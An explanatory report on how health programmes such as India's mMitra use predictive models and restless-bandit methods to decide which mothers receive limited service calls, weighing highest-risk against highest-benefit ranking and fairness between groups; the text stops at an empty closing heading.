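# Using AI risk prediction to decide who gets limited health outreach, and whether the result is fair

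## What is being rationed, and what does the model predict?

Health programmes that phone or visit people at home often have far more people enrolled than their staff can contact. Some now decide whom to contact first using a predictive model, a program that estimates from past records what each person is likely to do next. The best-documented case is mMitra, a free phone service for pregnant women and new mothers in India. The Mumbai non-profit ARMMAN started it in 2013, and researchers at Google later helped ARMMAN choose which women its health workers should call.

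*Increasing Impact of Mobile Health Programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 20,000 women were joining each month, but health workers could call only 1,000 women a week. That is about 4,300 calls a month, or roughly one for every five new women. About 22% of women, or 4,400 of each month's intake, dropped out within three months. So even with a perfect list of the early dropouts, calling each of them once would have used up every call, leaving none for women who drop out later.

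Calling women below the World Bank's international poverty line first would do little to shorten the list, because about 90% of the women lived below it (the figure is 94% elsewhere in the same paper).

SAHELI, the system that ranks the women, went into use in April 2022, and the research project behind it ended in the summer of 2025. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, report that more than 350,000 mothers benefited. At 1,000 calls a week, staff could have phoned only about half that many in that time, so the figure probably counts every woman the system considered, including those nobody phoned.

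### What every mother gets, and what only some get

Every woman in mMitra receives automated messages with one to two minutes of recorded health advice. They come once or twice a week, timed to her stage of pregnancy or her baby's age, until the child is a year old. She chooses the language and time of day, and according to ARMMAN's *mMITRA* page, the service makes nine attempts to deliver each message. None of this depends on a ranking. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) compared ways of choosing which women to phone, and women in every group kept receiving the same automated messages.

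The limited resource is the service call, in which a health worker phones a mother, explains what the messages are for and encourages her to keep listening. The worker can also fix practical problems. If ARMMAN has the wrong delivery date, a mother gets advice for the wrong week, and if the messages arrive while she is at work, she may never hear them. A mother ranked too low for a call still has access to the advice but may keep receiving it in a form she can't use.

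Verma and colleagues reached 306 women to ask about service calls they had received a year earlier, and 134 remembered the call. Half of those said they listened more regularly because they now knew more about mMitra, and another 28 credited a corrected delivery date, a new time slot or a new phone number. Thirty said the call had not really helped. These answers probably overstate how much the calls helped, because they exclude the women who had forgotten theirs, but they show that a call can work by persuading women to listen or by fixing a practical problem.

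### The terms of the problem

Capacity is the number of contacts that staff can make in a given period, such as mMitra's 1,000 service calls a week. A ranking puts everyone eligible in order, and the cut-off is the place in that order where contacts stop. In mMitra the cut-off falls where capacity runs out, after the thousandth name. Other programmes set it in advance. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that American health systems use to pick patients for extra nursing attention and appointments. The hospital in the study automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile of the tool's scores, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

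A risk score estimates how likely a bad outcome is if staff do nothing extra. The benefit of a call is how much it changes that chance. Suppose a mother has a score of 0.8, meaning an estimated 80% chance of dropping out without a call. If a call would lower that to 75%, the benefit is five percentage points. If a call would lower her neighbour's chance from 40% to 15%, the benefit is 25 points, five times as large, although the neighbour's risk is half as great.

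Risk is much easier to estimate than benefit. ARMMAN's logs include many women whom nobody called, and staff can see what happened to them. Benefit is harder to estimate because nobody can observe the same mother in the same week both with and without a call. Obermeyer and colleagues describe how health systems usually avoid this problem by assuming that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most, and ranking by predicted need alone.

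A model also needs something measurable to learn from, called a proxy label, which is rarely exactly what the programme cares about. The American tool predicted what each patient would cost, as a proxy for how ill the patient would be. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to reach the same score. ARMMAN wants mothers and infants to be healthy, but its telephone logs record listening time, so the proxy in mMitra is engagement, meaning that a woman listens to at least one automated message in a week for more than 30 seconds.

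Equality gives groups the same share or chance of outreach, while equity gives each group what it needs to reach comparable outcomes. Suppose a tenth of the mothers in a programme never went to school. Equality would give them 100 of 1,000 service calls. Equity might give them 200, if they need about twice as many calls as other mothers to end up listening as much. Individuals can't usefully share a single phone call. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) point out in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* that when a good can't be divided, treating people equally has to mean giving them equal chances of getting it.

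### How the prediction work began

The Google collaboration started by predicting which women would stop listening to ARMMAN's automated messages. ARMMAN records whether each call connected and how long the woman stayed on the line. *Missed calls, Automated Calls and Health Support* (Nishtala, Kamarthi and colleagues, 2020) analysed these records for 329,489 women who had registered in 2018, covering about 70 million call attempts. It also used information the women gave ARMMAN when they joined, including age, schooling, income and who owned the phone.

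They built a short-term model and a long-term model. The short-term model used four weeks of a woman's call history to predict whether she would go the next two weeks without listening to any message for 30 seconds. Their best neural network was right 83% of the time. A random forest, a simpler method that pools the votes of many decision trees, was right 70% of the time. But the random forest used only enrolment details, so part of the gap may come from the call history rather than the more complex model.

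The long-range model used a woman's first two months to predict at least the following six. Nishtala and colleagues labelled a woman high-risk if she listened for 30 seconds to fewer than half of the messages she answered, so a woman who answered fifteen and listened that long to five would count. The best network was right 76% of the time and a random forest 73%, while labelling every woman low-risk would have been right 58% of the time. The network was right between 79% and 84% of the time for women who joined in November 2019, partly because more of them were low-risk and the model was better at recognising low-risk women.

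The forecast was respectable, but it made far too long a call list. By the long-range label, 35,520 of the 85,076 women in the data (42%) were high-risk. The same share of a monthly intake of 20,000 would be more than 8,000 women, about twice as many as the staff could call. The 42% includes women who stayed enrolled but mostly hung up early, so it isn't comparable to the 22% who dropped out within three months. Tuning made the list longer still, because the team set the model to miss as few high-risk women as possible, which produces more false alarms.

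The label also excluded women who seldom picked up, because the researchers needed at least 24 answered messages in the months they were predicting to judge how a woman listened. They used a separate model to predict who those women would be. Of the 162,301 women in that data, nearly half had fewer than a quarter of their messages connect. Neural networks barely improved on the random forest at this task.

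Nishtala, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, then explained why a better forecast would not be enough. ARMMAN could not ring everyone the model flagged, and a forecast of low listening over many months did not show who would gain most from a call in a given week. Women stop listening and start again, sometimes unprompted. In a pilot from October 2020 to February 2021, staff deliberately left one group of flagged women alone, and 23% of them still went on to listen to more than half of the messages they answered. Calls to that 23% would have gone to women who were going to resume listening anyway. The team switched to a restless multi-armed bandit, a method that re-ranks the women each week by how much difference a call is likely to make.

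### Choosing without a model

A model is worth using only if it does better than rules a programme could run from a spreadsheet. The simplest rule is to make no extra calls. Until the study by Mate and colleagues, ARMMAN's standard practice was to ring women who asked for a call by leaving a "missed call" (ringing the service and hanging up). This takes very little staff time but reaches very few women. Over the study's seven weeks, each group of about 7,700 women made fewer than about 160 such requests.

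Waiting for requests is a form of first come, first served, and if many more women asked, the quickest would get the calls. Persad and colleagues reject that rule for scarce medical care because it favours people who are better off, better informed and able to queue without worrying about a job or a child. Their objection applies fairly directly to mMitra. A woman who shares her husband's phone, or who doesn't know that a health worker will call back if she leaves a missed call, will find it harder to ask, and she may well be one of those having trouble with the messages.

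Calling in order of enrolment looks similar, but the programme works down its own register, so women can't get a call sooner by pressing for one. Taneja and Tambe (2022), in *Using ML to Boost Engagement with a Maternal and Child Health Program*, describe it as ARMMAN's own approach to service calls. It is easy to run, it reaches a cross-section of women, and staff can do more or less of it as time allows. Its weakness is that the wait keeps growing if women enrol faster than staff can call them. If staff started with an empty register, and each month 20,000 women joined and 4,300 got a call, after a year staff would have worked through only the first two and a half months of enrolments. They would be ringing women who had joined more than nine months earlier, many of whom would have stopped listening long before. Mate and colleagues tested the rule on women who had all enrolled within a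 single month, so this backlog did not arise in their study.

A lottery has no such backlog. If staff drew names from each month's intake, every new mother would have about a one-in-five chance of a call, whatever her schooling or her husband's income. Persad and colleagues say lotteries are quick, hard to corrupt and possible to run with little information about the people in them. Random selection also lets a programme measure the effect of its calls by comparing the women who were drawn with those who were not. But a lottery ignores who would benefit from a call, so some calls would go to women who already listen to every message, and others to numbers that no longer work. Persad and colleagues would use a lottery only alongside other principles.

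Lotteries are also unpopular, though perhaps less so in India. In *Lottery or Triage?*, Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025) asked 15,380 people in 14 countries to rate, from 0 to 100, how appropriate a method was for allocating COVID-19 vaccines in a hypothetical shortage. Half rated a lottery, which averaged 37, and half rated a committee of doctors, which averaged 61. In India the gap was narrower, at 62 against 70, but the Indian respondents came from an online panel and lived mostly in cities, so they are a poor guide to what mMitra's mothers would think. Missing a vaccine in a pandemic is also more serious than missing a phone call, so the ratings may not apply to mMitra.

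### Two disputes

The rest of the report deals with two main disagreements, and the first is about who should get outreach. A highest-risk rule ranks people by risk score and a highest-benefit rule ranks them by estimated benefit, so the lists can differ, as the two neighbours above show. The highest-risk rule has popular support. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* (Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey in Switzerland in which 84% of people without medical training thought it fair to give donor organs to the sickest first. Persad and colleagues reject that principle outright, in part because it ignores how much good the treatment would do. Missing an outreach call is less serious than missing a transplant, and a programme can call again next month, but the disagreement is similar.

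The other dispute is about how to judge fairness between groups. ARMMAN wanted its service calls to favour women with lower incomes and less schooling, which puts equity ahead of equality. Others might ask that each group get calls in proportion to its numbers, or that the same score mean the same need in every group. Obermeyer and colleagues note that a single system cannot in general meet all these standards. Somebody therefore has to choose among them, and that choice decides which mothers get a call.

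## Does an outreach call help most the person at highest risk?

Sometimes it does, but a risk score alone can't show whether it does in a particular programme. If x stands for what the programme knows about a woman, such as her age, schooling and listening record, the benefit of calling her can be written as

benefit(x) = P(drops out without a call, given x) − P(drops out with a call, given x).

A risk score estimates only the first of these chances. Ranking women by risk identifies those who would benefit most only if the benefit rises with risk. That would happen if, for example, a call cut every woman's chance of dropping out by a tenth of its value. The chance would then fall by nine percentage points for a woman at 90% and by two for a woman at 20%.

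### A worked example

Suppose a programme has 300 women and enough staff for 100 calls. The women are of three kinds, with 100 of each. Kind L have largely lost touch with the service, and a call lowers their dropout rate from 90% to 85%. Kind P are persuadable, and a call lowers their rate from 60% to 35%. Kind S are steady listeners, and a call lowers their rate from 15% to 10%. The poorer half of the 300 women consists of 70 of kind L, 40 of kind P and 40 of kind S.

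| Who gets the 100 calls | Calls to poorer women | Dropouts among the 150 poorer women | Dropouts among the 150 richer women | Gap | All dropouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 93 | 72 | 21 | 165 |
| Kind L (highest-risk rule) | 70 | 89.5 | 70.5 | 19 | 160 |
| Kind P (highest-benefit rule) | 40 | 83 | 57 | 26 | 140 |
| Names drawn by lottery (average) | 50 | 87.8 | 65.5 | 22.3 | 153.3 |

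Calling kind L prevents 5 dropouts and calling kind P prevents 25. A lottery would prevent about 12, so in this programme the highest-risk rule does worse than choosing people at random.

The poorer women avoid 10 dropouts with 40 calls under the highest-benefit rule, compared with 3.5 dropouts with 70 calls under the highest-risk rule. But the richer women avoid more, 15, because they make up 60 of the 100 persuadable women. The highest-benefit rule therefore widens the gap in dropouts between the groups from 21 to 26, whereas the highest-risk rule would narrow it to 19.

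So a rule can leave both groups better off and still widen the gap between them. Someone who judges fairness by the number of calls or by the gap would choose the highest-risk rule here, while someone who wants as few poorer women as possible to drop out would choose the highest-benefit rule. The formal fairness criteria in a later section make this choice explicit.

### Where estimates of benefit come from

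No real programme starts out knowing these percentages, and its own records can be misleading. If staff had always called kind L and nobody else, the logs would show that 85% of the women they called dropped out, against 37.5% of the women they didn't call. Simply comparing those figures would wrongly suggest that calls drive women away. Records can just as easily make calls look more helpful than they are. Women who ask for a call are probably already keen on the service, so many of them would stay without one.

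A lottery removes the problem, because the women staff call and the women they don't then differ only by chance. Among women with the same x, the difference between the two groups' dropout rates then estimates the benefit of a call. Data without a lottery can also work if the two groups are comparable for some other reason. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025), a review, lists the conditions. One is that, after the analyst has adjusted for everything on record, nothing else that affects the outcome also influenced who was treated. The data must also include treated and untreated people of every kind. If staff never call women of kind S, collecting more records won't show what a call would do for them.

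Even with a lottery, researchers can estimate only the average benefit in a group of similar people, not the benefit to one person. To find the groups, they often use a causal forest, a program that splits the people in a trial into smaller and smaller groups, each time choosing the split that makes the estimated benefit differ most between the groups. It does this thousands of times on different samples of the data. It then estimates the average benefit for people like a given person by comparing the treated and untreated people who most often land in the same groups as that person.

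### Experiments on the two rules

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) compared the rules using reminders to American college students to renew their applications for federal financial aid, which they must do every year. In 2017 the City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural-science non-profit, ran an experiment with 25,167 community college students who had not yet renewed. They sent extra texts and emails to a randomly chosen half. By the June deadline 43% of that half had filed, compared with 37% of those who got only the college's usual emails.

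Because the draw had decided who got reminders, Athey and colleagues could estimate how many students would have filed under other rules. For each rule, they took the students whose treatment in the draw matched what the rule would have assigned, and weighted their results to represent all the students. They also ranked each student with a model that hadn't been trained on that student's result, so that a rule couldn't look good just because its model had been trained on the results used to judge it.

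They then supposed that the university could remind only half of the students. Choosing them at random would produce half of the gain from reminding everyone. Reminding the students least likely to file, which is the highest-risk rule, would produce less than a third of that gain. Reminding the students who would benefit most, as estimated by a causal forest, would produce about 68% of it.

A simpler method did better still, at about 75%. It used the same prediction of who would file without a reminder, but put students in the middle of the range first and the least likely filers last. The method assumes that a reminder adds the same amount to every student's log-odds of filing (the logarithm of the chance of filing divided by the chance of not filing). Students near 50% therefore gain most: a reminder that raises a 50% chance to 56% would raise a 5% chance only to about 6.3%, and a 95% chance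 to about 96%. Some of the least likely filers had already left college, and reminders did less for them.

A service call can do more than a text message because it can also fix practical problems. Women who have stopped listening to mMitra may therefore gain more from a call than the students least likely to file for aid gained from a text. But the same pattern has appeared outside student aid. Athey and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ascarza of a customer-retention programme, which, like the mMitra calls, aimed to stop people leaving. Choosing the customers most likely to leave worked considerably worse than choosing by estimated effect.

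In medicine, *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach* (Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa, 2023) reported a much bigger difference. The study pooled 10,672 people from two trials that had randomly assigned patients to a target for systolic blood pressure (the upper of the two readings) of under 120 or under 140. The highest-risk rule gave the stricter target to everyone with a reading of 130 or more. The highest-benefit rule gave it to everyone a causal forest predicted would benefit. The stricter target cut the chance of a heart attack, stroke or similar event within three years by an average of 1.65 percentage points under the highest-risk rule and 9.36 points under the highest-benefit rule.

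The size of that difference is hard to believe. About 79% of the people with readings of 130 or more benefited from the stricter target. If they gained 9.36 points on average, the stricter target must have raised the risk of the other 21% by about 27 points to bring the average down to 1.65. The 9.36 also covers people with readings below 130, who may have gained more, but then their gain would be implausibly large. Each rule also treated everyone who met its threshold, so the study doesn't show how the rules would compare with the same number of places. The study is good evidence that high blood pressure is a poor guide to who gains from the stricter target, but it only weakly supports any estimate of how much better a programme would do by ranking people on benefit.

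Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) studied the same choice in an anti-poverty programme in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000, three quarters of an average household's yearly spending, to households with thatched roofs in rural western Kenya. Researchers chose at random which villages got the money. Haushofer and colleagues then predicted how poor each of 4,749 households would be without the money and how much the money would raise its consumption. They based these predictions on 16 facts of the kind welfare programmes already collect, such as household size and major assets.

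The half of households predicted to be poorest only partly overlapped with the half predicted to gain most from the money. Without the money, people in the poorest half consumed 45% less than people in the half predicted to gain most, but the money raised consumption 64% more in the latter group. Larger households tended to gain more, and households headed by young or old people were more likely to be poor.

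To weigh need against gain, Haushofer and colleagues weighted each household's gain more heavily the poorer the household would be without help. For small gains, the value of helping a household is roughly its gain multiplied by this weight. Across a conventional range of weights, including some that strongly favoured the poor, the best list always had at least as many of the households that gained most as of the poorest. In the published version, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) concluded that choosing by poverty alone makes sense only for someone with "extremely redistributive" preferences.

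### High risk and no measurable benefit

A trial in Camden, New Jersey, tested a programme that concentrated on people at very high risk. The Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers used daily hospital data to find patients with repeated admissions, an approach called hotspotting. These patients made up less than 0.5% of the city's population but accounted for 11% of its hospital spending. After patients left hospital, a team of nurses, social workers and community health workers visited them, went with them to appointments and helped them apply for benefits.

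Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, randomly assigned 800 of these patients to the programme or to usual care. All had at least two chronic conditions and had been in hospital at least once in the six months before the admission at which they enrolled. Patients in the programme received an average of 7.6 home visits and 8.8 phone calls. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the programme group and 61.7% of the usual-care group were back in hospital. After adjustment, the programme group's rate was 0.82 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.97 points lower to 7.61 points higher. The programme could still have had a modest benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

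The Camden programme reached patients at high risk, and their readmission rate was about twice what the researchers had assumed when planning the trial. But the programme had no detectable effect on readmissions. Finkelstein and colleagues note that in several randomised trials, other programmes that help patients after they leave hospital cut readmissions substantially, and that Camden's patients had more complex medical and social problems. This is consistent with help working better for people at somewhat lower risk, but the programmes also differed in other ways, and the Camden trial included no lower-risk patients for comparison.

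Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, reexamined 782 of the patients and found that those who participated more had lower readmission rates at 30 and 90 days. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because patients who participate more may differ in other ways, and because some of the team worked for the Coalition. Still, it suggests that benefit may have varied a good deal among these high-risk patients.

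The trial also shows why before-and-after comparisons are unreliable for people at high risk. Among patients in the programme, admissions fell by 38 percentage points between the six months before enrolment and the six months after, but they fell by a similar amount among patients who had usual care. Without a control group, the programme would have looked highly effective.

Regression to the mean can make an outreach programme look effective when it isn't. Suppose that 1,000 people each have a 20% chance of going into hospital in any six months, and a programme enrols the 200 who went in during the previous six months. About 40 of them will go in during the next six months even if the programme does nothing. The 80% fall occurs because the programme enrolled people after an unusually bad period.

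A programme that phones women because they have just stopped listening faces the same problem, and some of the women ARMMAN left alone in its pilot did start listening again. One way to measure how much people change without help is to observe them before helping them. In a Dutch trial of care for similar patients, described in the protocol *Hotspotters Project*, groups start receiving extra help at different times, after two to eight months of observation, so the researchers can see how far their use of care falls beforehand.

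### The case for calling those at highest risk

These results don't prove the highest-risk rule wrong. Many people think that those in the greatest need have a claim to help even if others would gain more from it, as most of the Swiss public did about donor organs. Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, note that policymakers may value offering help to people in great need for its own sake.

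In the worked example, calling kind L prevents 5 dropouts and calling kind P prevents 25. A programme that cares about dropouts would therefore have to value preventing one in kind L more than five times as highly as preventing one in kind P before it chose kind L. Someone could also argue that the worst off are owed the attention of a call, whatever it achieves. That position is coherent, but it's hard to hold when a health worker has only 1,000 calls a week to make and the call does very little for the person who receives it.

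A better response to this kind of need is to offer something other than a call. Inoue argues that finding people at high risk who gain little from a treatment should prompt a search for treatments that would work for them. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that a government could give cash to those who can make most use of it while working to remove whatever stops the poorest from benefiting. This only helps if somebody pays for the alternative; otherwise, a programme that drops kind L from its call list abandons those women.

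Another argument for the highest-risk rule is that estimates of benefit are noisy. Suppose a trial calls half of the women in a programme, and about half of all the women drop out of the programme. The trial would need about 3,100 women to have an 80% chance of detecting an average benefit of five percentage points. It would need about 12,500 to have the same chance of detecting that the benefit is five points larger for one half of the women than for the other. Most health programmes don't have a trial that large, but they usually have plenty of records from which to predict risk.

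Athey and colleagues had this problem even with tens of thousands of students. The actual differences in benefit between students were only about 55% to 79% as large as their causal forest had predicted. In one case, a group the forest ranked higher gained less than one it ranked lower. Their 75% result came from a method that relied on predicted risk, which they could estimate well, and assumed a simple relation between risk and benefit. That assumption suited their data, but they warn that it could fail elsewhere.

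A woman's risk of dropping out also limits how much a call can help her. A call can lower a 15% risk by at most 15 percentage points, but it could in principle lower a 90% risk by 90. Skipping women at very low risk is therefore a sensible guess when a programme has no evidence about benefit. Prioritising the women at highest risk is a weaker guess, since some may be at high risk because their phone numbers no longer work.

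Finally, a ranking by benefit counts only the outcomes that somebody measured. In Kenya, Haushofer and colleagues found some evidence that poorer households gained more on a food security index, although better-off households gained more in consumption. They suspect that the index favoured small households, since a fixed sum goes further among fewer people. When they looked at total food consumption, the usual trade-off between need and benefit returned. Still, a charity that aimed to stop people skipping meals might reasonably have targeted the poorest.

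Inoue describes a similar split in a randomised study in Oregon of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Blood pressure improved most among people who had spent little or nothing on health care before, while depression improved most among older people with extensive health problems. No single list would have been best for both outcomes. In mMitra, a call may also reassure a frightened mother or lead her to a clinic, and the telephone logs record neither. Choosing the people at highest risk has the same problem, because a risk score also predicts a proxy label, as the American tool that predicted cost did.

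### Learning about benefit while still treating need

A programme that always calls the women at highest risk can't learn how a call would affect anyone else. It also can't tell whether its calls work, because it has no uncalled high-risk women to compare with those it calls. Choosing whom to call entirely by lottery would let the programme measure both effects, but staff may be unwilling to pass over women they think need help.

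Wilder, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Welle, of the human services department in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, propose a compromise. Each person gets a chance of help, p(x), that rises with need but is never quite 0 or 1. A draw then decides. The method chooses the chances so as to make

the average of 1/p(x) + 1/(1 − p(x))

as small as possible. This expression measures how uncertain the estimate of the average benefit will be. It equals 4 when p is 50%, about 11 when p is 90% and about 101 when p is 99%, so near-certainty is very costly to learning. The programme also sets two limits: the average chance can't exceed its capacity, and the help must reach at least a chosen level of need. Need can be a risk score or any other measure the programme prefers.

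In the worked example, staff might give women of kind L an 80% chance of a call, kind P 13% and kind S 7%. That uses 100 calls on average and reaches about 81 women who would otherwise drop out, compared with 90 if staff call only kind L. By the formula above, the programme would need about 2.3 times as many women as an even lottery to estimate the average benefit equally well. This plan would prevent 7.6 dropouts, compared with 5 if staff call only kind L, because some calls go to kind P.

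The programme's analysis has to allow for women's unequal chances of getting a call. Women of kind S had only a 7% chance, so each one who got a call counts as about 14 women of that kind. One round of 300 women would be far too few, since staff would call only about 13 of kind P. After ten rounds, the margin of error on the estimated benefit would be about nine points either way for kind P and five for kind L, which is enough to tell a benefit of 25 points from one of 5.

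Wilder and Welle tried their method on two sets of Allegheny County records. One covered 9,213 people who had been eligible for housing assistance, and the bad outcome was four or more emergency department visits in a year. The other covered 76,052 people released from jail, and the bad outcome was a return to jail within a year. The method kept 90% of the best possible targeting and needed about 1.5 to 3 times as many people as an ordinary randomised trial. The usual alternative is to keep a strict cut-off and compare people just above it with people just below. This needed 4 to 10 times as many people as a trial and estimates the benefit only for people near the cut-off.

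Making the method reach need equally among Black and White people barely increased the number of people required. However, the two groups had similar risk scores in these data, and the increase could be larger where scores differ more.

Wilder and Welle ran these simulations on real records but made up the effect of the help, which in their main analysis cut everyone's risk by a tenth. The results therefore show how efficiently a programme could learn, not whether the county's services work. The method also focuses on the average benefit, so it learns most about people near the cut-off and up to 1.5 times more slowly about those at the extremes of need. If the main question is whether calls help the women at highest risk, a programme can set the method to estimate the benefit for them alone, and it then gives up less targeting for the same precision. But it would learn much less about women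 like kind P, whom a call helps most in the worked example.

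## How does the system used in India's mMitra programme choose whom to call?

At the start of each week, SAHELI estimates how much listening a service call would add for each eligible mother, and puts the mothers with the highest estimates on the call list. This is a highest-benefit rule that counts the benefit over many weeks. The longer period matters because women in mMitra start and stop listening on their own. A call that gets a woman to listen next week may keep her listening for months, or she may stop again a week later.

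### Two states and four probabilities

Each week, the model treats a mother as engaging or not engaging. In the model, her state next week depends only on her state this week and on whether a health worker calls her. Each mother therefore has four probabilities of engaging next week, one for each combination of current state and call or no call.

The programme scores one point for each mother who engages in a week, and points in later weeks count for slightly less. The planner can call at most k of the N mothers each week and tries to get the highest total score. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, because a gambler with few coins must also choose which machines to play. This one is "restless" because mothers' engagement keeps changing even when nobody calls them.

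The model treats a woman who stopped listening last week the same as one who stopped five weeks ago. It also assumes that a call affects only the following week, after which her old probabilities apply again. But if a health worker moves the messages to an hour when a mother is at home, her chance of listening should improve for good, so the model probably undervalues calls that fix practical problems like this.

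Even this simple model is too hard to solve exactly. In Mate and colleagues' pilot, the model ranked 7,668 women, each of whom could be in either state. That gives 2 to the power of 7,668 possible combinations, a number with more than 2,300 digits. The best call list this week depends on the best list next week for each of those combinations. Computer scientists have shown that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, which means no known method solves large cases in a reasonable time.

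### What one call is worth

It is much easier to work out what a single call to a single mother is worth. Suppose that a call raises a mother's chance of engaging next week by d. Let r be her chance of staying engaged without a call minus her chance of becoming engaged without a call. This number measures how far next week's state carries over into the week after. The call adds d to her chance of engaging next week, d × r to her chance the week after, d × r × r the week after that, and so on. If each week counts b times as much as the week before it, the total is

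value of one call = bd / (1 − br).

The table applies this to three invented mothers, none of whom listened last week.

| | Asha | Bina | Chitra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of engaging next week, no call | 10% | 50% | 2% |
| Chance of engaging next week, with a call | 50% | 80% | 7% |
| Gain from the call (d) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Chance of staying engaged once engaged, no call | 90% | 60% | 60% |
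| Carry-over (r) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Value of one call, b = 0.9 | 1.29 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Value of one call, b = 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The highest-risk rule would put Chitra first, since she has a 98% chance of not listening next week. But a call would hardly change that, so calling her is the least valuable of the three options. A call raises Bina's chance of listening next week nearly as much as Asha's, but Bina often starts and stops listening by herself, so the effect is almost gone a week later. Asha tends to stay in the same state, so if a call gets her listening, she will probably continue. That makes a call to her worth more than four times as much as a call to Bina.

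Calling the women who would gain the most in the next week can do worse than calling women at random, because this rule looks only one week ahead. Mate and colleagues showed this in a simulation that mixed women who sometimes miss messages but start listening again without a call with women who may never return once they stop. They designed the simulation to be difficult for the rule, but it is plausible, since 48% of the women in the pilot were unlikely to recover unaided. Mate and colleagues defined this as having less than a 20% chance of starting to listen again in a given week without a call.

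The value of b is a judgement about how much the future matters, and it can change who gets a call. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2022) lists a value of 0.59 for its experiments with mMitra data. At that value, a week of listening five weeks from now counts for 7% as much as a week of listening today, compared with 59% if b is 0.9. A fourth mother, with d = 0.15 and r = 0.8, would rank above Bina with b at 0.9, where a call to her is worth 0.48, but below Bina with b at 0.59, where it is worth 0.17.

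### The Whittle index

The formula assumes that a mother gets only one call. A planner who can call her again needs a more general method, which the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed in 1988.

Suppose that the planner receives a payment for each week in which a mother gets no call, in the same units as the values in the table. With no payment, a call is worthwhile if it helps her at all. With a very large payment, it is better to leave her alone. Somewhere in between, calling and not calling are equally good. The smallest payment that makes them equal is her Whittle index:

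W(s) = the smallest λ for which Q(s, no call) = Q(s, call).

s is the mother's current state, and λ is the payment, which researchers call a subsidy. Q is the total discounted score, including any payments, from making that choice this week and the best choice every week after.

If the payment were 0.2, the planner would call Asha and Bina but not Chitra, and if it were 0.5, the planner would call only Asha. Raising the payment until only k mothers are still worth calling gives the week's list, which is the k mothers with the highest indexes. The computer can work out each mother's index separately, so doubling the number of mothers only doubles the work. It finds each index by trying a payment, checking whether calling or not calling is better, and narrowing the range until the two are equally good.

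For a mother who isn't listening, the index equals the value of one call, provided that a call to her while she was listening would be worth less. It differs for mothers who are listening. Suppose that a call to Asha in a week when she is listening would raise her chance of carrying on from 90% to 95%. By the one-call formula this is worth 0.16. But that assumes nobody would call her if she stopped. In fact a health worker could call her then, with a 50% chance of getting her listening again, so stopping would be less costly. Allowing for this, her index is

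0.9 × 0.05 / (1 − 0.9 × (0.95 − 0.50)) = 0.08.

Asha's index is therefore 0.08 while she is listening and 1.29 when she stops. Ranking women this way mostly directs calls to those who have stopped listening and are predicted to start again if called. In the first week of the pilot, all the calls chosen by the model went to women who were not engaging, compared with 64% of calls made in order of enrolment.

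Ranking by the index may not give the best possible list. The index is meaningful only if raising the payment never makes the planner switch from leaving a mother alone to calling her, a condition called indexability. Under some further conditions, the ranking gets close to the best possible plan as the number of people grows. According to Wang and colleagues, the ranking usually performs well in practice if the four probabilities are right, but in mMitra nobody knows those probabilities.

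### Estimating the probabilities from sparse records

A mother's own record is too short to show how she responds to staff calls. She may be in the programme for only a few weeks before she stops listening, and staff may never have called her. In the records Wang and colleagues used, staff called 18 of every 639 women each week, or about 3%.

Mate and colleagues got round this by pooling data from similar women. They sorted 4,238 women who had enrolled between May and July 2020 into 40 clusters and treated everyone in a cluster as having the same four probabilities. They compared four ways of forming the clusters. Three started from the women's enrolment details, and their estimates of how women behave without a call had a typical error of about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fourth grouped women by their behaviour in weeks without a call, and its error was 0.027.

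That comparison favours the fourth method, which forms its clusters from the same numbers used to calculate the error. A new mother has no record yet, so assigning her to a cluster is harder. To do this, the team trained a random forest on enrolment details such as age, education, income and stage of pregnancy.

Using more clusters makes the women in each one more alike but leaves fewer past calls per cluster to estimate a call's effect. Even with 40 clusters, a few had no usable data on calls, so the researchers filled the gaps with a rule of thumb. For the deployed system, Verma and colleagues tried between 1 and 100 clusters and chose 20. Adding more made little difference to how alike the women in each cluster were.

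The researchers also tested how well the system could predict new mothers' behaviour without a call. Its estimates were off by 0.40 on average when it used only enrolment details, 0.38 when it used only a woman's first six weeks of listening, and 0.37 when it used both. These errors are large, since guessing 50% for every woman could never be wrong by more than 0.50. Part of the error may come from the "true" values, which are based on a few weeks of each woman's record and are themselves uncertain.

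Verma and colleagues chose to group women by their enrolment details alone, even though this was the least accurate option, because it spread them most evenly across the clusters. If most women were in a few big clusters, many would share the same index, and the system would have to choose among them at random. But spreading women out helps only if they are in the right clusters, which evenness doesn't measure.

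The method is weakest at estimating how much a call helps, which matters most in choosing whom to call. Verma and colleagues, like Mate and colleagues, clustered women by how they behave without calls, because the data mostly cover that behaviour. Two women who behave alike without calls may respond differently to one, but the model gives them the same d. Benefit is also easy to misjudge when staff choose whom to call, as the earlier comparison of risk and benefit showed. Calling women in order of enrolment avoids much of this problem, because the order doesn't depend on how they have been listening. Wang and colleagues trained their model on the women in the pilot whom staff had called in that order.

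### The weekly list

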